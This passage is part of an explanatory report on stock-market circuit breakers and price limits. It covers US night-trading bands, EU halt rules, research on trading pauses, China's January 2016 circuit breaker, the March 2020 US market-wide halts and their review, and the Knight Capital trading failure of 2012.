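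The existing bands apply only during the day, so night trading required new rules. In August 2026 the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) approved temporary bands from 9.00 p.m. to 4.00 a.m., which the exchanges expected to start on 6 December 2026. These are much wider than the daytime bands and stay fixed all night. They use two reference prices, the day's official close and the last trade as of 7.45 p.m., so that they reflect news released after the close. The lower limit is 20% below the lower price, and the upper limit is 20% above the higher one. If a stock closed at $25 and its last trade as of 7.45 p.m. was at $26, it could trade that night between $20.00 and $31.20.

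When a stock reaches a limit at night, trading does not pause automatically, but the listing exchange may halt it at its discretion, for example if orders keep arriving outside the band. A halted stock stays closed for the rest of the night session. The SEC reasons that it is better to reopen a stock when more people are trading, which makes sense because a reopening auction with few participants might set a poor price. But the arrangement leaves the decision to halt to whoever is on duty at night, and the LME's experience with nickel shows how much can depend on those people. The exchanges plan to collect data on the first months and then propose permanent rules.

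The bands end at 4.00 a.m. because companies often publish results before the market opens, and the exchanges wanted prices to be free to respond. No bands apply between 4.00 a.m. and 9.30 a.m., when the daytime bands start.

The European Union leaves far more to each exchange. Its main trading law, the MiFID II directive, requires trading venues to be able to halt or constrain trading after a large price move, but sets no common percentage or duration. *Market impacts of circuit breakers*, a 2020 working paper by Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues for the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), found that only about half of the venues examined published their thresholds. Halts lasted about four minutes on average at most venues, but one in Milan lasted 50 minutes. In 2024 the EU amended the directive to require exchanges to publish the principles behind their halt settings, and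 gave member states until September 2025 to write this into national law.

### Evidence on whether pauses calm prices

The ESMA paper is one of the broadest studies of single-stock halts. Guillaumie and colleagues followed 10,000 financial instruments between April and December 2016 and recorded 8,896 halts on 20 trading venues. They compared the ten minutes before and after 4,250 of these halts, leaving out those near the open or close and those in quick succession because they would have distorted the comparison.

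Volatility, measured by how much the price varied around its average, was lower after the halt, but the gap between buying and selling prices was wider, which makes trading more expensive. Both changes were small. The gap grew by an average of 0.79 basis points, less than one cent on a €100 share. In the first two minutes the gap grew by more than that, and volatility did not fall by a statistically significant amount.

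The results differed on 24 June 2016, the day after Britain voted to leave the EU, when the sample contained 1,250 halts. More than half of them came within ten minutes of another halt in the same stock. The paper compares the market before the first halt in each such series with the market after the last.

| Halts | Average change in volatility | Average change in gap between buying and selling prices |
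|---|---|---|
| Isolated halts, April to December 2016 | −1.7 basis points | +0.8 basis points |
| Isolated halts, 24 June 2016 | −8.7 basis points | −8.3 basis points |
| Repeated halts, 24 June 2016 | −24.3 basis points | −59.7 basis points |

Trading halts happen when a price is moving unusually fast, and unusually fast movements tend to slow down anyway, so calmer trading after halts in a crisis is not good evidence that halts work best then. On the morning after the vote, markets would probably have become calmer with or without halts. Guillaumie and colleagues acknowledge that they have no measure of what would have happened without the halts. Comparing halted stocks with stocks that almost reached their thresholds would help, but they could not do this because so many venues kept the thresholds secret.

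The paper offers better evidence on whether a halt helps traders find the right price. It measures how much of the price ten minutes after the halt, excluding what the earlier trend predicted, was already captured by the reopening auction. Reopening auctions captured about a third, compared with an eighth for ordinary midday auctions, so most of the adjustment took place after continuous trading resumed.

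*How Effective are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2017) makes the comparison that the ESMA paper lacked. It matches all 1,513 pauses on Nasdaq from June 2010 to June 2014 with sharp price moves in the same stocks before June 2010, when no pause rule existed. The difference between the two groups estimates the effect of a pause.

Pauses tended to break the price trend. Traders began to place orders against it even before trading stopped, apparently because the coming pause protected them from a continuing slide. Soon after the pause began, the orders entered during it also gave a good indication of where the price would settle, which suggests that having a pause matters more than its exact length. However, volatility and trading volume were higher than in the comparison group before the pause and for up to 30 minutes after it, and trading became more expensive. The published version,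 *How effective are trading pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2019), concludes that pauses cause extra volatility and do not cool markets off.

The two studies can both be right, because volatility may fall after a pause, as the ESMA paper found, but more slowly than it would have without one. The Nasdaq study is more informative about causation, but it depends on markets before June 2010 being comparable to markets afterwards. Hautsch and Horvath checked that volatility and ease of trading were similar in the two periods, which supports the comparison, although other things may have changed after the Flash Crash. Their data end before the reforms to reopening auctions, so part of the disturbance they measured may have come from a restart procedure that the exchanges have since replaced.

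The sample also covers pauses under two rules. The emergency rule produced 400 pauses on Nasdaq in almost three years, and Limit Up-Limit Down produced 1,113 in about fifteen months. Hautsch and Horvath think the newer rule is more sensitive to brief price swings because its five-minute average lags behind the current price.

Other researchers disagree about the magnet effect. The rise in volatility before Nasdaq's pauses looks like a magnet effect, but *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) found that trading slowed as prices approached single-stock limits. The SEC introduced the 2010 pauses for some groups of stocks before others, so Brogaard and Roshak, whose work the ESMA paper reviews, could compare stocks with and without the rule. They found fewer and smaller extreme price moves where the rule applied, and no sign of a magnet effect. This comparison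 avoids much of the before-and-after problem, and the findings suggest that a pause rule can help even on days when it pauses no trading.

Cui and Gozluklu (2016), in *Intraday Rallies and Crashes*, found that the US single-stock pauses also affected stocks that were still trading. In Europe a share often trades on several venues, and a halt on its main exchange does not oblige the others to stop. Guillaumie and colleagues found that even when the other venues stayed open, trading there dried up because investors waited for the main exchange's auction to set a price.

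## China's circuit breaker of January 2016

China began using a market-wide circuit breaker on Monday 4 January 2016. By Thursday evening regulators had decided to suspend it, because it had closed the stock market for the day twice in four days and seemed to have sped up the selling.

The CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, lost 45% between June and August 2015. That September the exchanges proposed a market-wide trading halt in their *Notice Of Soliciting Opinions On Regulations Of Circuit Breaker Mechanism For Index* (2015). They kept an older rule that no single stock may rise or fall by more than 10% in a day.

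Wenhui Daily (2015), a Shanghai newspaper, described the final version of the rule in December. If the CSI 300 rose or fell 5% from the previous close, shares and index futures would stop trading for 15 minutes. A 5% move from 2.45 p.m. onwards, or a 7% move at any time, would close the market for the rest of the day. The exchanges had first planned a 30-minute halt, but investors thought that too long. Some market participants also objected that stocks with daily price limits hardly needed a circuit breaker as well, and suggested loosening those limits and pausing individual stocks instead. Officials replied that the new rule had a different purpose because it applied to the whole market.

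### The two closures

The official times come from notices that Hong Kong's exchange passed on to its members, each headed *Notification on Circuit Breaker Announcement* (2016).

| Event | Monday 4 January | Thursday 7 January |
|---|---|---|
| Index down 5%, trading halts | 1.12 p.m. | 9.42 a.m. |
| Trading resumes | 1.27 p.m. | 9.57 a.m. |
| Index down 7%, market closes | 1.33 p.m. | 9.58 a.m. |
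| Trading between the two limits | about 6 minutes | 1 to 2 minutes |

On Monday the index was about 4% down for most of the morning. It reached the first limit 12 minutes after the lunch break, and the second limit closed the market almost an hour and a half early. Before trading began on Tuesday, a spokesman for the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) defended the rule, saying that the halt had calmed the market to some extent and that investors needed time to get used to it. Science and Technology Daily (2016) printed the statement in full.

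On Thursday the index opened 1.66% down and kept falling. According to Tang (2016), a reporter at Wenhui Daily, the falls overshot both limits because the exchanges needed time to combine prices from two cities and stop their systems. Trades continued until 9.43.02 at the first halt, when the index was down 5.38%, and until 9.59.09 at the second, when it was down 7.21%. The market had traded for about 14 minutes, which made this the shortest trading day on record in China, according to the World Economic Forum's *What just happened to China's stock markets?* (2016).

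The CSRC suspended the rule that evening. According to Kankanews (2016), its spokesman said that some investors had traded early as the index neared a limit, which made the index reach the limit sooner. He called this a magnet effect and said it outweighed the rule's benefits.

### How a limit can attract the price

Two decades earlier, Avanidhar Subrahmanyam's *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994) had described such an effect, showing that a halt rule can make prices more variable by causing people to trade sooner. In the paper's model, a group of investors need to trade for reasons such as raising cash, and have no special information about what shares are worth. Without a halt rule, they divide their orders between two trading periods, because one large order would move the price against them. When the price is close to a limit, waiting becomes risky, since a halt could cancel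 the second period. They therefore trade more in the first period, which pushes the price further and makes a halt more likely.

Suppose the index is down 4.2% and several funds must sell 20 billion yuan of shares by the close. Selling 10 billion lowers the index by half a percentage point, and new buyers restore it within an hour. If the funds sell in two equal batches an hour apart, the index never falls below −4.7%. If they fear a halt at 5% and sell everything at once, the index drops a full percentage point to −5.2% and trading stops. There was no news about the companies, and without the halt rule the index would have stayed above −5%.

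Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, derived a magnet effect without assuming that anyone has to sell. Greenwald and Stein had justified halts by pointing to flaws in how markets handle orders, so this model uses a market without those flaws. Everyone has the same information and can trade at any moment. Investors differ only in their forecasts, and the optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy extra shares. If the price falls by a set percentage from the open, the market closes for the rest of the day.

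The optimists sell early because of their debts. An investor with borrowed money can sell some shares whenever the price falls, but only while the market is open. After a closure, a further drop in value could leave the investor owing more than the shares are worth, so the optimists in the model pay off all their loans by the moment of closure. They can only sell to the pessimists, so the price has to drop to what the pessimists think the shares are worth, however little of the market's wealth the pessimists own. Investors know this in advance, so the price begins to fall before it reaches the limit.

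In the model's main numerical case, the limit is 5% and the pessimists expect growth to be two percentage points a day lower than the optimists do. A quarter of the way through the day, the pessimists' valuation is therefore about 1.5% lower. Suppose a share opened at 100 yuan, bad news has cut the optimists' valuation to 96.45, and the pessimists think it is worth 95. After losses that morning, the optimists hold about 80% of all wealth. Without a circuit breaker, the price is roughly the average of the two valuations weighted by wealth, or 96.16 yuan, a fall of less than 4%. With a circuit breaker, the price falls to 95 yuan, which reaches the 5% limit, and the market closes.

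Volatility also rises near the limit. In the same case, daily volatility peaks at about 3.2% without a circuit breaker, but with one it reaches 6% at the limit early in the day and 4.5% late in the day, when a closure would be shorter. The rule makes daily price ranges above 6.5% rarer but those between 4.5% and 6.5% more common.

These results depend partly on how far the price could fall during a closure. Chen and colleagues also tried a version in which prices move in small steps, which limits the possible loss and lets optimists keep some of their loans. In that version, the circuit breaker still lowered prices and increased volatility when optimists owned 30% or 60% of the wealth. When they owned 90%, as they do at the start of the main case, it raised prices and reduced volatility.

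### Tests of the magnet effect

Market-wide halts are rare, so researchers have few to study. *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues, is the most direct test of the Chinese rule. It uses minute-by-minute data on index futures from the four days with the rule and the ten trading days before it. As the index approached the 5% limit, the chance of a price jump (a sudden move too large for ordinary volatility to explain) rose, but volatility and the chance of a further fall in the next minute did not rise significantly.

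They found 10 jumps in 624 minutes under the rule (1.6% of minutes), compared with 13 in 2,700 minutes before it (0.5%). The average jump was also more than twice as large under the rule. In a control period without the rule, the index also moved far enough that the rule would have halted trading, but its distance from the hypothetical limit had no significant effect on jumps. Demand for immediate trades increased near the limit while the supply of waiting orders stayed about the same, which fits the idea that people hurry to trade.

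Ten jumps are a small sample, though, from a single bad week. The study also leaves out all data after the first halt on each day, because the halt could distort the results. It cannot show whether a magnet effect operated between 5% and 7%, where the falls were fastest.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) tested the published version of their model on US data. According to Vereckey, the data cover E-mini futures from 2013 to 2020, including the four halts of March 2020. As the market neared its limit, volatility and trading volume rose, and sharp falls became more likely than sharp rises. Volatility rose faster close to the limit. All of this matches the model, but prices also tend to become more volatile in a large fall when no halt is near, so it is hard to say how much of the pattern the limit caused.

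The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry body, reached a different conclusion using only trades and quotes from March 2020. It found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts, when a magnet effect should have made them rush to trade. The federation's members run circuit breakers and have an interest in the result, but the minutes just before a halt are the right period to study. An earlier study by Goldstein and Kavajecz, which Jian and colleagues cite, found behaviour consistent with a magnet effect on the New York Stock Exchange in October 1997.

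There is more data on price limits for single stocks, but the results are equally mixed. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) mentions a study of 439 Taiwanese stocks that found the magnet effect at both upper and lower limits, and another of US Treasury bond futures in which prices tended to turn back. Clapham found no magnet effect in 3,271 interruptions on two European exchanges. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) reports the opposite, a cooling-off effect.

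*The Applicability of Chinese Circuit Breaker*, which used Chinese share prices from 2015, also found no magnet effect at the 10% limits on single stocks, although a falling index strengthened the pull of those limits, especially for large companies. Results for single stocks may understate the effect of a market-wide rule like China's, because an investor who cannot sell one stock can usually sell another unless the whole market is closed.

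### Explanations for the failure

The CSRC's spokesman said that the rule was "not the main reason" for the slump, although its harm outweighed its benefit (Fortune, *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout*, 2016). Investors had other reasons to sell. Li (2016), in the *China Securities Journal*, lists a falling yuan, a plunge in oil prices, overnight losses on American and European markets and weak manufacturing figures. A ban on share sales by large shareholders was also about to expire, and the CSRC had denied in Tuesday's statement a rumour that they would sell more than a trillion shares. Jian and colleagues write that no major economic news arrived while the rule was in force, which is hard to reconcile with Li's list.

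These worries probably explain why the index was already down 4% on Monday morning. The speed of its fall after each reopening is harder to explain. Gao Ting, a strategist at the bank UBS, thought investors sold faster because they feared being unable to sell later. In an analysis published by the news site cnyes (2016), he pointed out that the last six minutes of trading on Monday accounted for 11% of the day's turnover in CSI 300 shares.

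That figure is less striking than it looks, because investors had just been unable to trade for 15 minutes. The halt and the six minutes after it made up about 14% of the session up to the closure. The speed of Thursday's fall has a similar explanation. Before the first halt the index was losing almost 0.3 percentage points a minute, and if trading had continued at that rate, the loss would have passed 7% by 9.50. The drop after 9.57 could have been the fall that the halt postponed, as Fama's objection to price limits would predict. Monday offers better evidence of a magnet effect, since the index had been fairly steady for hours.

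Another explanation is that the new rule clashed with the daily limits on single stocks. Yan (2015), a finance professor in Hong Kong, had reported the objection the previous September that a closure at 7% would in effect tighten the 10% limit on every stock to 7%. The stock limits could also block sellers before the market closure did. An index is an average, so by the time it is down 7%, many of its stocks have fallen 10% and can fall no further, which leaves sellers without buyers. By the close on Monday 1,318 stocks were at their lower limit, and on Thursday nearly 2,000 were. Anyone holding shares that could still trade had good reason to sell them before the whole market shut.

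The single-stock limits had not prevented the crash of summer 2015 on their own, and regulators kept them when they dropped the circuit breaker. In January, these limits probably mattered mainly because they restricted how high the circuit breaker's thresholds could be set. If no stock can lose more than 10% in a day, the index can hardly do so either. Regulators therefore had to set both thresholds below 10%, and could not have copied the American thresholds of 13% and 20% without first loosening the single-stock limits.

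### How far apart limits should be

China's limits closely resembled the ones that had failed in the United States in October 1997.

| Rule | First limit | Second limit | Gap | Time from reopening to second limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, October 1997 | 4.5%: 30 minutes | 7.1%: one hour | 2.6 points | 24 minutes |
| China, January 2016 | 5%: 15 minutes | 7%: rest of the day | 2 points | 6 minutes; 1 to 2 minutes |
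| US, since April 2013 | 7%: 15 minutes | 13%: 15 minutes | 6 points | not reached in March 2020 |

The Chinese and American rules differ even more in what happens at the second limit than in the gap between the limits. In China, once trading resumed after the first halt, a further fall of two points would close the market until the next day. On Thursday it took only 1.6 points, because the index had already fallen past the first limit when trading stopped. Under the current American rule, the second limit stops trading for 15 minutes, and only a 20% fall, 13 points beyond the first halt, ends the session. The effect in the model of Chen and colleagues comes from the fear of a long closure, so a 15-minute halt at the second limit should give people much less reason to hurry.

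Wider spacing between the thresholds might not have made the Chinese rule work. At the rate the market fell after Monday's reopening, it would have crossed a six-point gap in 18 minutes, and at Thursday's rate in about seven. Wider spacing would have helped more if it had also slowed the selling, as the theory of the magnet effect predicts, but the evidence for that is uncertain.

Vereckey reports that Chen advises setting limits in proportion to a market's normal volatility, which means wider limits in China than in the United States, but China's were narrower. Days after the exchanges proposed the rule, the China Securities Journal (2015) reported that the market had moved by more than 5% on 12 days since the start of July. A regulator could have concluded from this that halts would be frequent. Chen and colleagues add that such counts probably underestimate how often halts would occur,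 because they come from a period when no limit affected how people traded.

Regulators could also trigger halts at a set level of volatility instead of a set price. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a theoretical paper, finds that this weakens the magnet effect. Chen similarly recommends looking for direct signs of disorderly trading, since a large fall may only reflect bad news. But few investors could tell how close the market was to a volatility limit, while anyone can look up how far an index has fallen. Investors would therefore find it harder to rush to trade before a halt, but also to plan for one.

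## The four halts of March 2020 and the review that followed

The American limits of 7%, 13% and 20% took effect in April 2013, and the market did not reach any of them for almost seven years. In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, it reached the first limit four times in ten days. The exchanges reviewed how their own rule had worked, and the SEC relied on that review when it made the rule permanent.

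### The four halts

The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) gives the time of each halt to the second. The last two columns show how far the S&P 500 was below the previous trading day's close.

| Date | Trading halts | Reopening auctions begin | Lowest point | Close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 9 March | 9.34.13 a.m. | 9.49.13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| Thursday 12 March | 9.35.44 a.m. | 9.50.44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
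| Monday 16 March | 9.30.01 a.m. | 9.45.01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| Wednesday 18 March | 12.56.17 p.m. | 1.11.17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

Prices moved differently after each halt. On 9 March the index recovered to 5.5% down before falling again, and on 12 March it recovered less and then fell further. On 16 March prices were lower when trading resumed, recovered during the day, and dropped again in the last 35 minutes after President Trump said the virus might not be under control until July or August. On 18 March the index kept falling after the halt but rallied before the close.

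The third halt came one second after the market opened, although the Federal Reserve had cut interest rates almost to zero the day before. Most S&P 500 stocks had not yet finished their opening auctions. In 1987, the published index kept using old prices for stocks that had not opened. Since the disruption of August 2015, the index's publisher has used prices from all exchanges, which probably helped the index reflect the fall so quickly.

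S&P Dow Jones Indices, which publishes the index, calculates it every second, and a central data processor compares it with the day's limits. When the index crosses a limit, the processor alerts the exchanges, which then send a halt message for each stock they list. On each of the four days, trading stopped promptly in all of the more than 9,000 shares and funds, and in about 900,000 series of options.

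Futures stopped trading about a minute after stocks. The CME does not receive the processor's messages, so its staff listened for each halt on a conference call that the NYSE had already opened, then stopped trading manually. About 4,400 futures and options contracts traded at the CME in those gaps. The CME let those trades stand, whereas the stock options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 late trades. A minute's delay matters little in a 15-minute halt, but the simultaneous halt across all markets that the 1987 task force wanted still depended on manual coordination.

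### Who reviewed the rule

A review was already under way when the market fell. In late 2019 SEC staff had asked for a task force to evaluate market-wide halts. It met ten times between early 2020 and that summer, with about 45 people at each meeting from the exchanges, the SEC, the CFTC, the CME, trading firms and FINRA, which supervises American brokers. The task force decided to recommend changes only where it found a fault, because any change might have unintended effects.

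On 17 September 2020 the director of the SEC's Division of Trading and Markets formally asked the exchanges and FINRA for a fuller study. They set up the MWCB Working Group, made up of their own representatives and six advisers from the fund manager BlackRock, the bank Morgan Stanley and four trading firms: Citadel Securities, Hudson River Trading, Jane Street and Virtu Financial. The group submitted its report on 31 March 2021.

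The organisations that run the halts, and firms that trade through them, were therefore judging their own rule. They also understood the rule best and had the trading records, and SEC staff set many of the questions. But exchanges earn money from trading and would have to pay for changes to their systems, so they have reasons to find that a rule works as it is.

The group's findings on large trading firms show why outside scrutiny was useful. The group found that the five most active firms usually had a larger share of the reopening auctions than of the opening ones, and concluded that such firms were critically important to reopening the market. But the SEC pointed out that the data did not separate trades the firms made with their own money from orders they passed on for customers.

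### Whether the halts calmed the market

The MWCB Working Group compared the four halt days with January 2020, a quiet month, and with the other trading days between 24 February and 1 May, when prices were unusually volatile. It first looked for signs that the halts had driven buyers and sellers away. For the three morning halts, it added the shares traded in each stock's opening auction to those traded when the stock reopened. On average, the total was close to the size of a normal January opening auction. Every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and all other stocks within 30.

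To judge whether trading became calmer, the group measured how far the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices moved from one second to the next. These movements were larger on the halt days than in either comparison period, but soon shrank after trading resumed. In its detailed analysis, the group wrote that the movements settled at about the level of the other volatile weeks, and that only exchange-traded funds came close to January levels. Its conclusions, however, said that volatility in general had settled near January levels. The NYSE repeated this broader claim in its application to make the rule permanent, published in the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2021). The detailed analysis supports only the weaker claim that trading became about as volatile as on other days of the crisis.

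The SEC found the evidence that the halts calmed the market inconclusive. Three of the halts came so soon after the opening that there was little or no earlier trading to compare with. Volatility in American shares is normally highest at the opening and declines during the morning, so it would probably have declined on those days anyway. Some stocks seemed to become more volatile after trading resumed. However, the SEC accepted that the halts had caused no apparent harm.

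The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade association, reached a more favourable view in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility* (2022). Its researchers compared market conditions before and after each halt, using the smallest companies in the S&P 500 and companies just outside it. On average, prices steadied and selling pressure eased after a halt. The two groups of companies showed no significant difference, which suggests that index funds did not drive the result. However, dealers became more reluctant to supply liquidity after market-wide halts than after pauses in single stocks.

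*Circuit breakers and market quality* reports in its abstract that trading costs fell, but Investment Executive, a financial news site, reported that the study found a wider gap between buying and selling prices, which is itself a trading cost. The two may refer to different measures, or to different times after the halt. The study's before-and-after comparison is also biased in favour of halts, because heavy selling often eases by itself.

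Li and Yao (2023), in *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, tried to correct for this with a difference-in-differences method, which measures the change around a halt and subtracts the change in a comparison group that had no halt. They found that the halts made prices more volatile and widened the gap between buying and selling prices immediately after the reopening. The halts also increased trading volume, especially purchases of the stocks that had fallen hardest. Li and Yao conclude that the halts helped stabilise the market despite worsening trading conditions at first.

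The first result resembles what Hautsch and Horvath found for pauses in single stocks. The second gives some support to the idea behind the 1988 rule, that a pause gives buyers time to come forward. But the choice of comparison group matters a great deal, because a market-wide halt stops every American stock at once. Any comparison has to use other days or other markets, where conditions may have been different.

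Four halts in ten days provide much less evidence than four separate crises would, because they had the same underlying cause and traders learned from each one how to handle the next. The Federal Reserve also cut rates before the third halt and announced a lending programme for short-term debt the day before the fourth, so it is hard to separate the effect of a halt from the effect of the news.

The best comparison would be a similar fall without a halt. On 11 March the index fell as much as 6.07% and trading continued, but that was only one day, and the nearby limit may have influenced how people traded. In the autumn of 2008 the index fell more than 7% on several days without a halt, because the first limit was then 10%. But those falls came during a banking crisis, before single stocks had price bands.

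### The changes that the working group considered

In 2016 a subcommittee advising the SEC had recommended raising the first limit to 10%, partly because of China's experience that January. The MWCB Working Group saw no need, because the S&P 500 had fallen 7% below the previous close on only 16 days since 1962, including the four in March 2020. The group also argued that the limits had not drawn prices toward them, since the index fell past 7% after each halt but stopped short of 13%. That argument is weak, because a magnet effect would appear in how prices move before a halt, and the day's low is little evidence of that. The group drew no conclusion about the 20% limit, which the index had not come near.

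Halts just after the opening were more contentious, and after 9 March several members of the earlier task force doubted that they made sense. The task force considered three alternatives:

- start applying the limits at 9.45 a.m.
- set a higher first limit for the opening period, such as the first 15 minutes
- if futures had already fallen 7% before the opening, halt shares only at 13%

It rejected all three, and the working group agreed. The first 15 minutes are often the most volatile of the day, and important news could break at 9.29. Traders had also become used to the existing rule by the fourth halt, and a more complicated one would have brought new risks. Familiarity with a halt rule is valuable, but the same argument would support keeping almost any rule that has been used a few times.

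The halts stayed at 15 minutes, partly because the working group preferred not to change their length at the same time as the CME changed when it reopens index futures. Since October 2020 the CME has reopened them ten minutes into a market-wide halt, which gives share traders five minutes to see futures prices before their own market reopens.

The group also considered using another index, a futures contract or an exchange-traded fund as the trigger. But the price of a single traded product can jump for reasons unrelated to the wider market. On 21 December 2020 a burst of orders pushed the best-known S&P 500 fund from about $365 to $378.46 and back to $367.50 in less than a second. The group therefore kept the S&P 500 index, but warned that the index had no fully independent backup. S&P Dow Jones Indices calculates the index at three data centres, and said it intended to have a separate organisation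 calculate it too. In May 2021 the SEC charged the company over an undisclosed feature of a different index. The NYSE considered the case and still supported the S&P 500 as the trigger.

The SEC had asked years earlier whether a large number of single-stock pauses should also trigger a market-wide halt. This question could not be answered from the March 2020 halts, because few pauses preceded them. There were three pauses in S&P 500 stocks before the first halt, one before the fourth, and none before the second or third.

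The evidence was better for changing how Nasdaq reopened trading. Two other exchanges used auctions whose price limits widened step by step until orders could match, much like the procedure for single stocks after August 2015. Nasdaq did not yet use such auctions after market-wide halts. Exchange-traded funds that reopened without these limits were more likely to pause again within five or thirty minutes, though differences between the funds may explain part of this. Nasdaq has since adopted the same kind of auction.

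### From a pilot to a permanent rule

The 2012 rule began as a pilot, and the SEC extended it several times. In July 2021 the NYSE applied to make it permanent, with the other exchanges expected to follow. The NYSE also proposed that its most important trading firms take part in at least one test of the halts each year.

In its *Order Instituting Proceedings* (2021), the SEC questioned whether the proposed tests were enough. They would check that firms could receive halt messages and send orders afterwards, but not whether the limits still suited a changing market. The proposal also did not require the NYSE itself to take part. The SEC asked for public comments and received none.

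The additional duties developed through discussions with the industry. *Meeting with Exchange and Industry Representatives Concerning Market Wide Circuit Breaker Proposal* (Cohen, 2021) records that SEC officials met exchange and industry representatives, including four of the working group's six advisers, on 4 October 2021 and discussed a commitment to report after any halt or "near miss". The NYSE added new duties to its proposal in February 2022, and the SEC approved the permanent rule on 16 March, two days before the pilot was due to expire.

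| Event | What must happen | Report to the SEC |
|---|---|---|
| Each year | Designated firms join at least one test, and the exchange joins every industry-wide test | None required; the exchange keeps the results for the SEC to inspect |
| Any market-wide halt | The exchanges and the working group analyse it | Within six months, with recommendations |
| A market fall of more than 5% | The exchanges and the working group review it | Only if the group recommends a change |
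| A change to how an exchange reopens after a halt | The exchanges and the working group review it | Only if the group recommends a change |

Tests can reveal faults before a real halt occurs. According to the MWCB Working Group, the exchanges discovered that they planned to reopen in different ways when they prepared in 2019 to rehearse the morning after a 20% fall. They also found that the data processor would have rejected official closing prices on the day of the fall. They corrected both problems in March 2020.

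On 4 April 2025, the S&P 500 closed about 6% down after new American tariffs and Chinese retaliation. The fall was too small to trigger a halt but exceeded the 5% that requires a review. The limits have not changed since. Because the group only has to write a report when it recommends a change, it could review a fall like this one without publishing its reasoning. Requiring a short report after every review would fix this with little extra work.

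### Falls outside regular hours

The market-wide limits apply only from 9.30 a.m., but much of the fall in March 2020 happened before then. On the nights before the first three halts, E-mini futures fell to their overnight limit of 5% below the previous close. They stayed open but could not trade any lower, while a large exchange-traded fund that tracks the same index continued to fall. On the four halt days, the fund's price range before the opening was between 4.5% and 10%, compared with an average of 0.66% in January.

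*Market-wide circuit breakers*, by the trading firm Optiver, reports that futures and fund prices differed by more than 2% at times, and that the fund's share of trading in the two products rose from an average of 4% to 20%. Once the overnight limit ended, futures dropped to the level that the fund had already reached. Until then, investors who relied on futures could not protect themselves at a realistic price. The MWCB Working Group added that the limit hid whether shares were about to open 7% down. On 12 October 2020 the CME widened the overnight limit to 7% and added a 3.5% limit that moves with the price.

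Optiver went further, proposing that futures that reached the overnight limit halt for ten minutes, reopen after a five-minute auction and then be allowed to fall below that limit. Before the market opened, halts would cover shares and futures together. During the day, the exchanges would measure falls from the opening price instead of the previous close, perhaps with limits of 4%, 8% and 12%.

The last idea, measuring falls from the opening price, would prevent a halt one second after the opening. If the index opened 7% down, the first limit would be another 4% below that, or about 10.7% below the previous close. But if the market opened unchanged, a fall of only 4% would halt it, which is less than the 4.5% that traders considered too low in 1997. The change would also remove the pause when bad news arrives overnight. Such a pause occurred in Brazil on 26 October 2026, according to Optiver,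 when a surprise election result led to opening-auction prices low enough to trigger a market-wide halt. Optiver is a trading firm, which may partly explain why it regards a halt at the opening as a needless delay.

Night trading in American shares could bring back the gap between futures and funds. The night-time price bands due to start on 6 December 2026 apply to each security separately and do not halt the whole market. If index futures still stop at 7%, a fund that tracks the same index could fall by 20% or more in one night.

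A coordinated halt at night would need a different trigger, because many of the 500 stocks in the index may trade too rarely at night for the index to be reliable. Futures are the obvious candidate, but the working group rejected traded products because their prices can jump briefly. Such jumps are more likely when few people are trading. Requiring the price to stay at the limit for a set time could reduce false alarms, and the daytime rule for single stocks already requires 15 seconds.

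## Knight Capital and stop controls inside a trading firm

On 1 August 2012, a faulty program at Knight Capital, an American broker, made unintended trades for about 45 minutes while staff tried to work out what was wrong. The firm lost more than $460 million. Exchanges can halt a stock or a whole market, but only Knight could quickly stop its own program. The fullest account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

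### The server that missed an update

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, for itself and for customers. One of its systems, SMARS, split "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent those to the exchanges. The NYSE was starting a new programme for small investors' orders on 1 August, and Knight had to update SMARS to take part.

The new code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Knight's programmers reused the flag that had once been attached to orders to switch Power Peg on. While in use, Power Peg had counted the shares it traded and stopped when the parent order was complete. Knight moved that counter to another part of SMARS in 2005, and nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked without it.

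From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few of SMARS's eight servers at a time. A technician missed one server, and nobody noticed. No written procedure required a second technician to check the work. On 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth the reused flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders long after the exchanges had filled the parent orders.

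In this way, 212 small customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up holding $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others.

Staff looked for the fault while SMARS was still connected to the market. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. Those servers still had the old code, so new orders began to set off Power Peg there as well. In October, Knight put the trading loss at $461.1 million and took a further charge of $143 million for the damage to its brand and competitive position (Wagner, 2012, *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*).

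### Where a limit would have stopped it

Knight had several chances to prevent the failure or cut it short.

| Time | What happened | What could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| From 27 July | A technician misses one server | A second person's check of the installation |
| 8.01 a.m. | The first of 97 automatic emails reports the error "Power Peg disabled" | A rule that keeps SMARS out of the market until someone has explained the error |
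| 9.30 a.m. | SMARS sends out far more orders than it received | An automatic comparison of orders leaving SMARS with orders entering it |
| Soon after 9.30 | Unwanted shares build up in an account with a $2 million limit | A link that blocks new orders once the account reaches its limit |
| Over 45 minutes | The firm's positions reach billions of dollars | A capital limit for the whole firm that blocks new orders |
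| During the repair | Staff remove the working code | An instruction to disconnect SMARS first and diagnose it afterwards |

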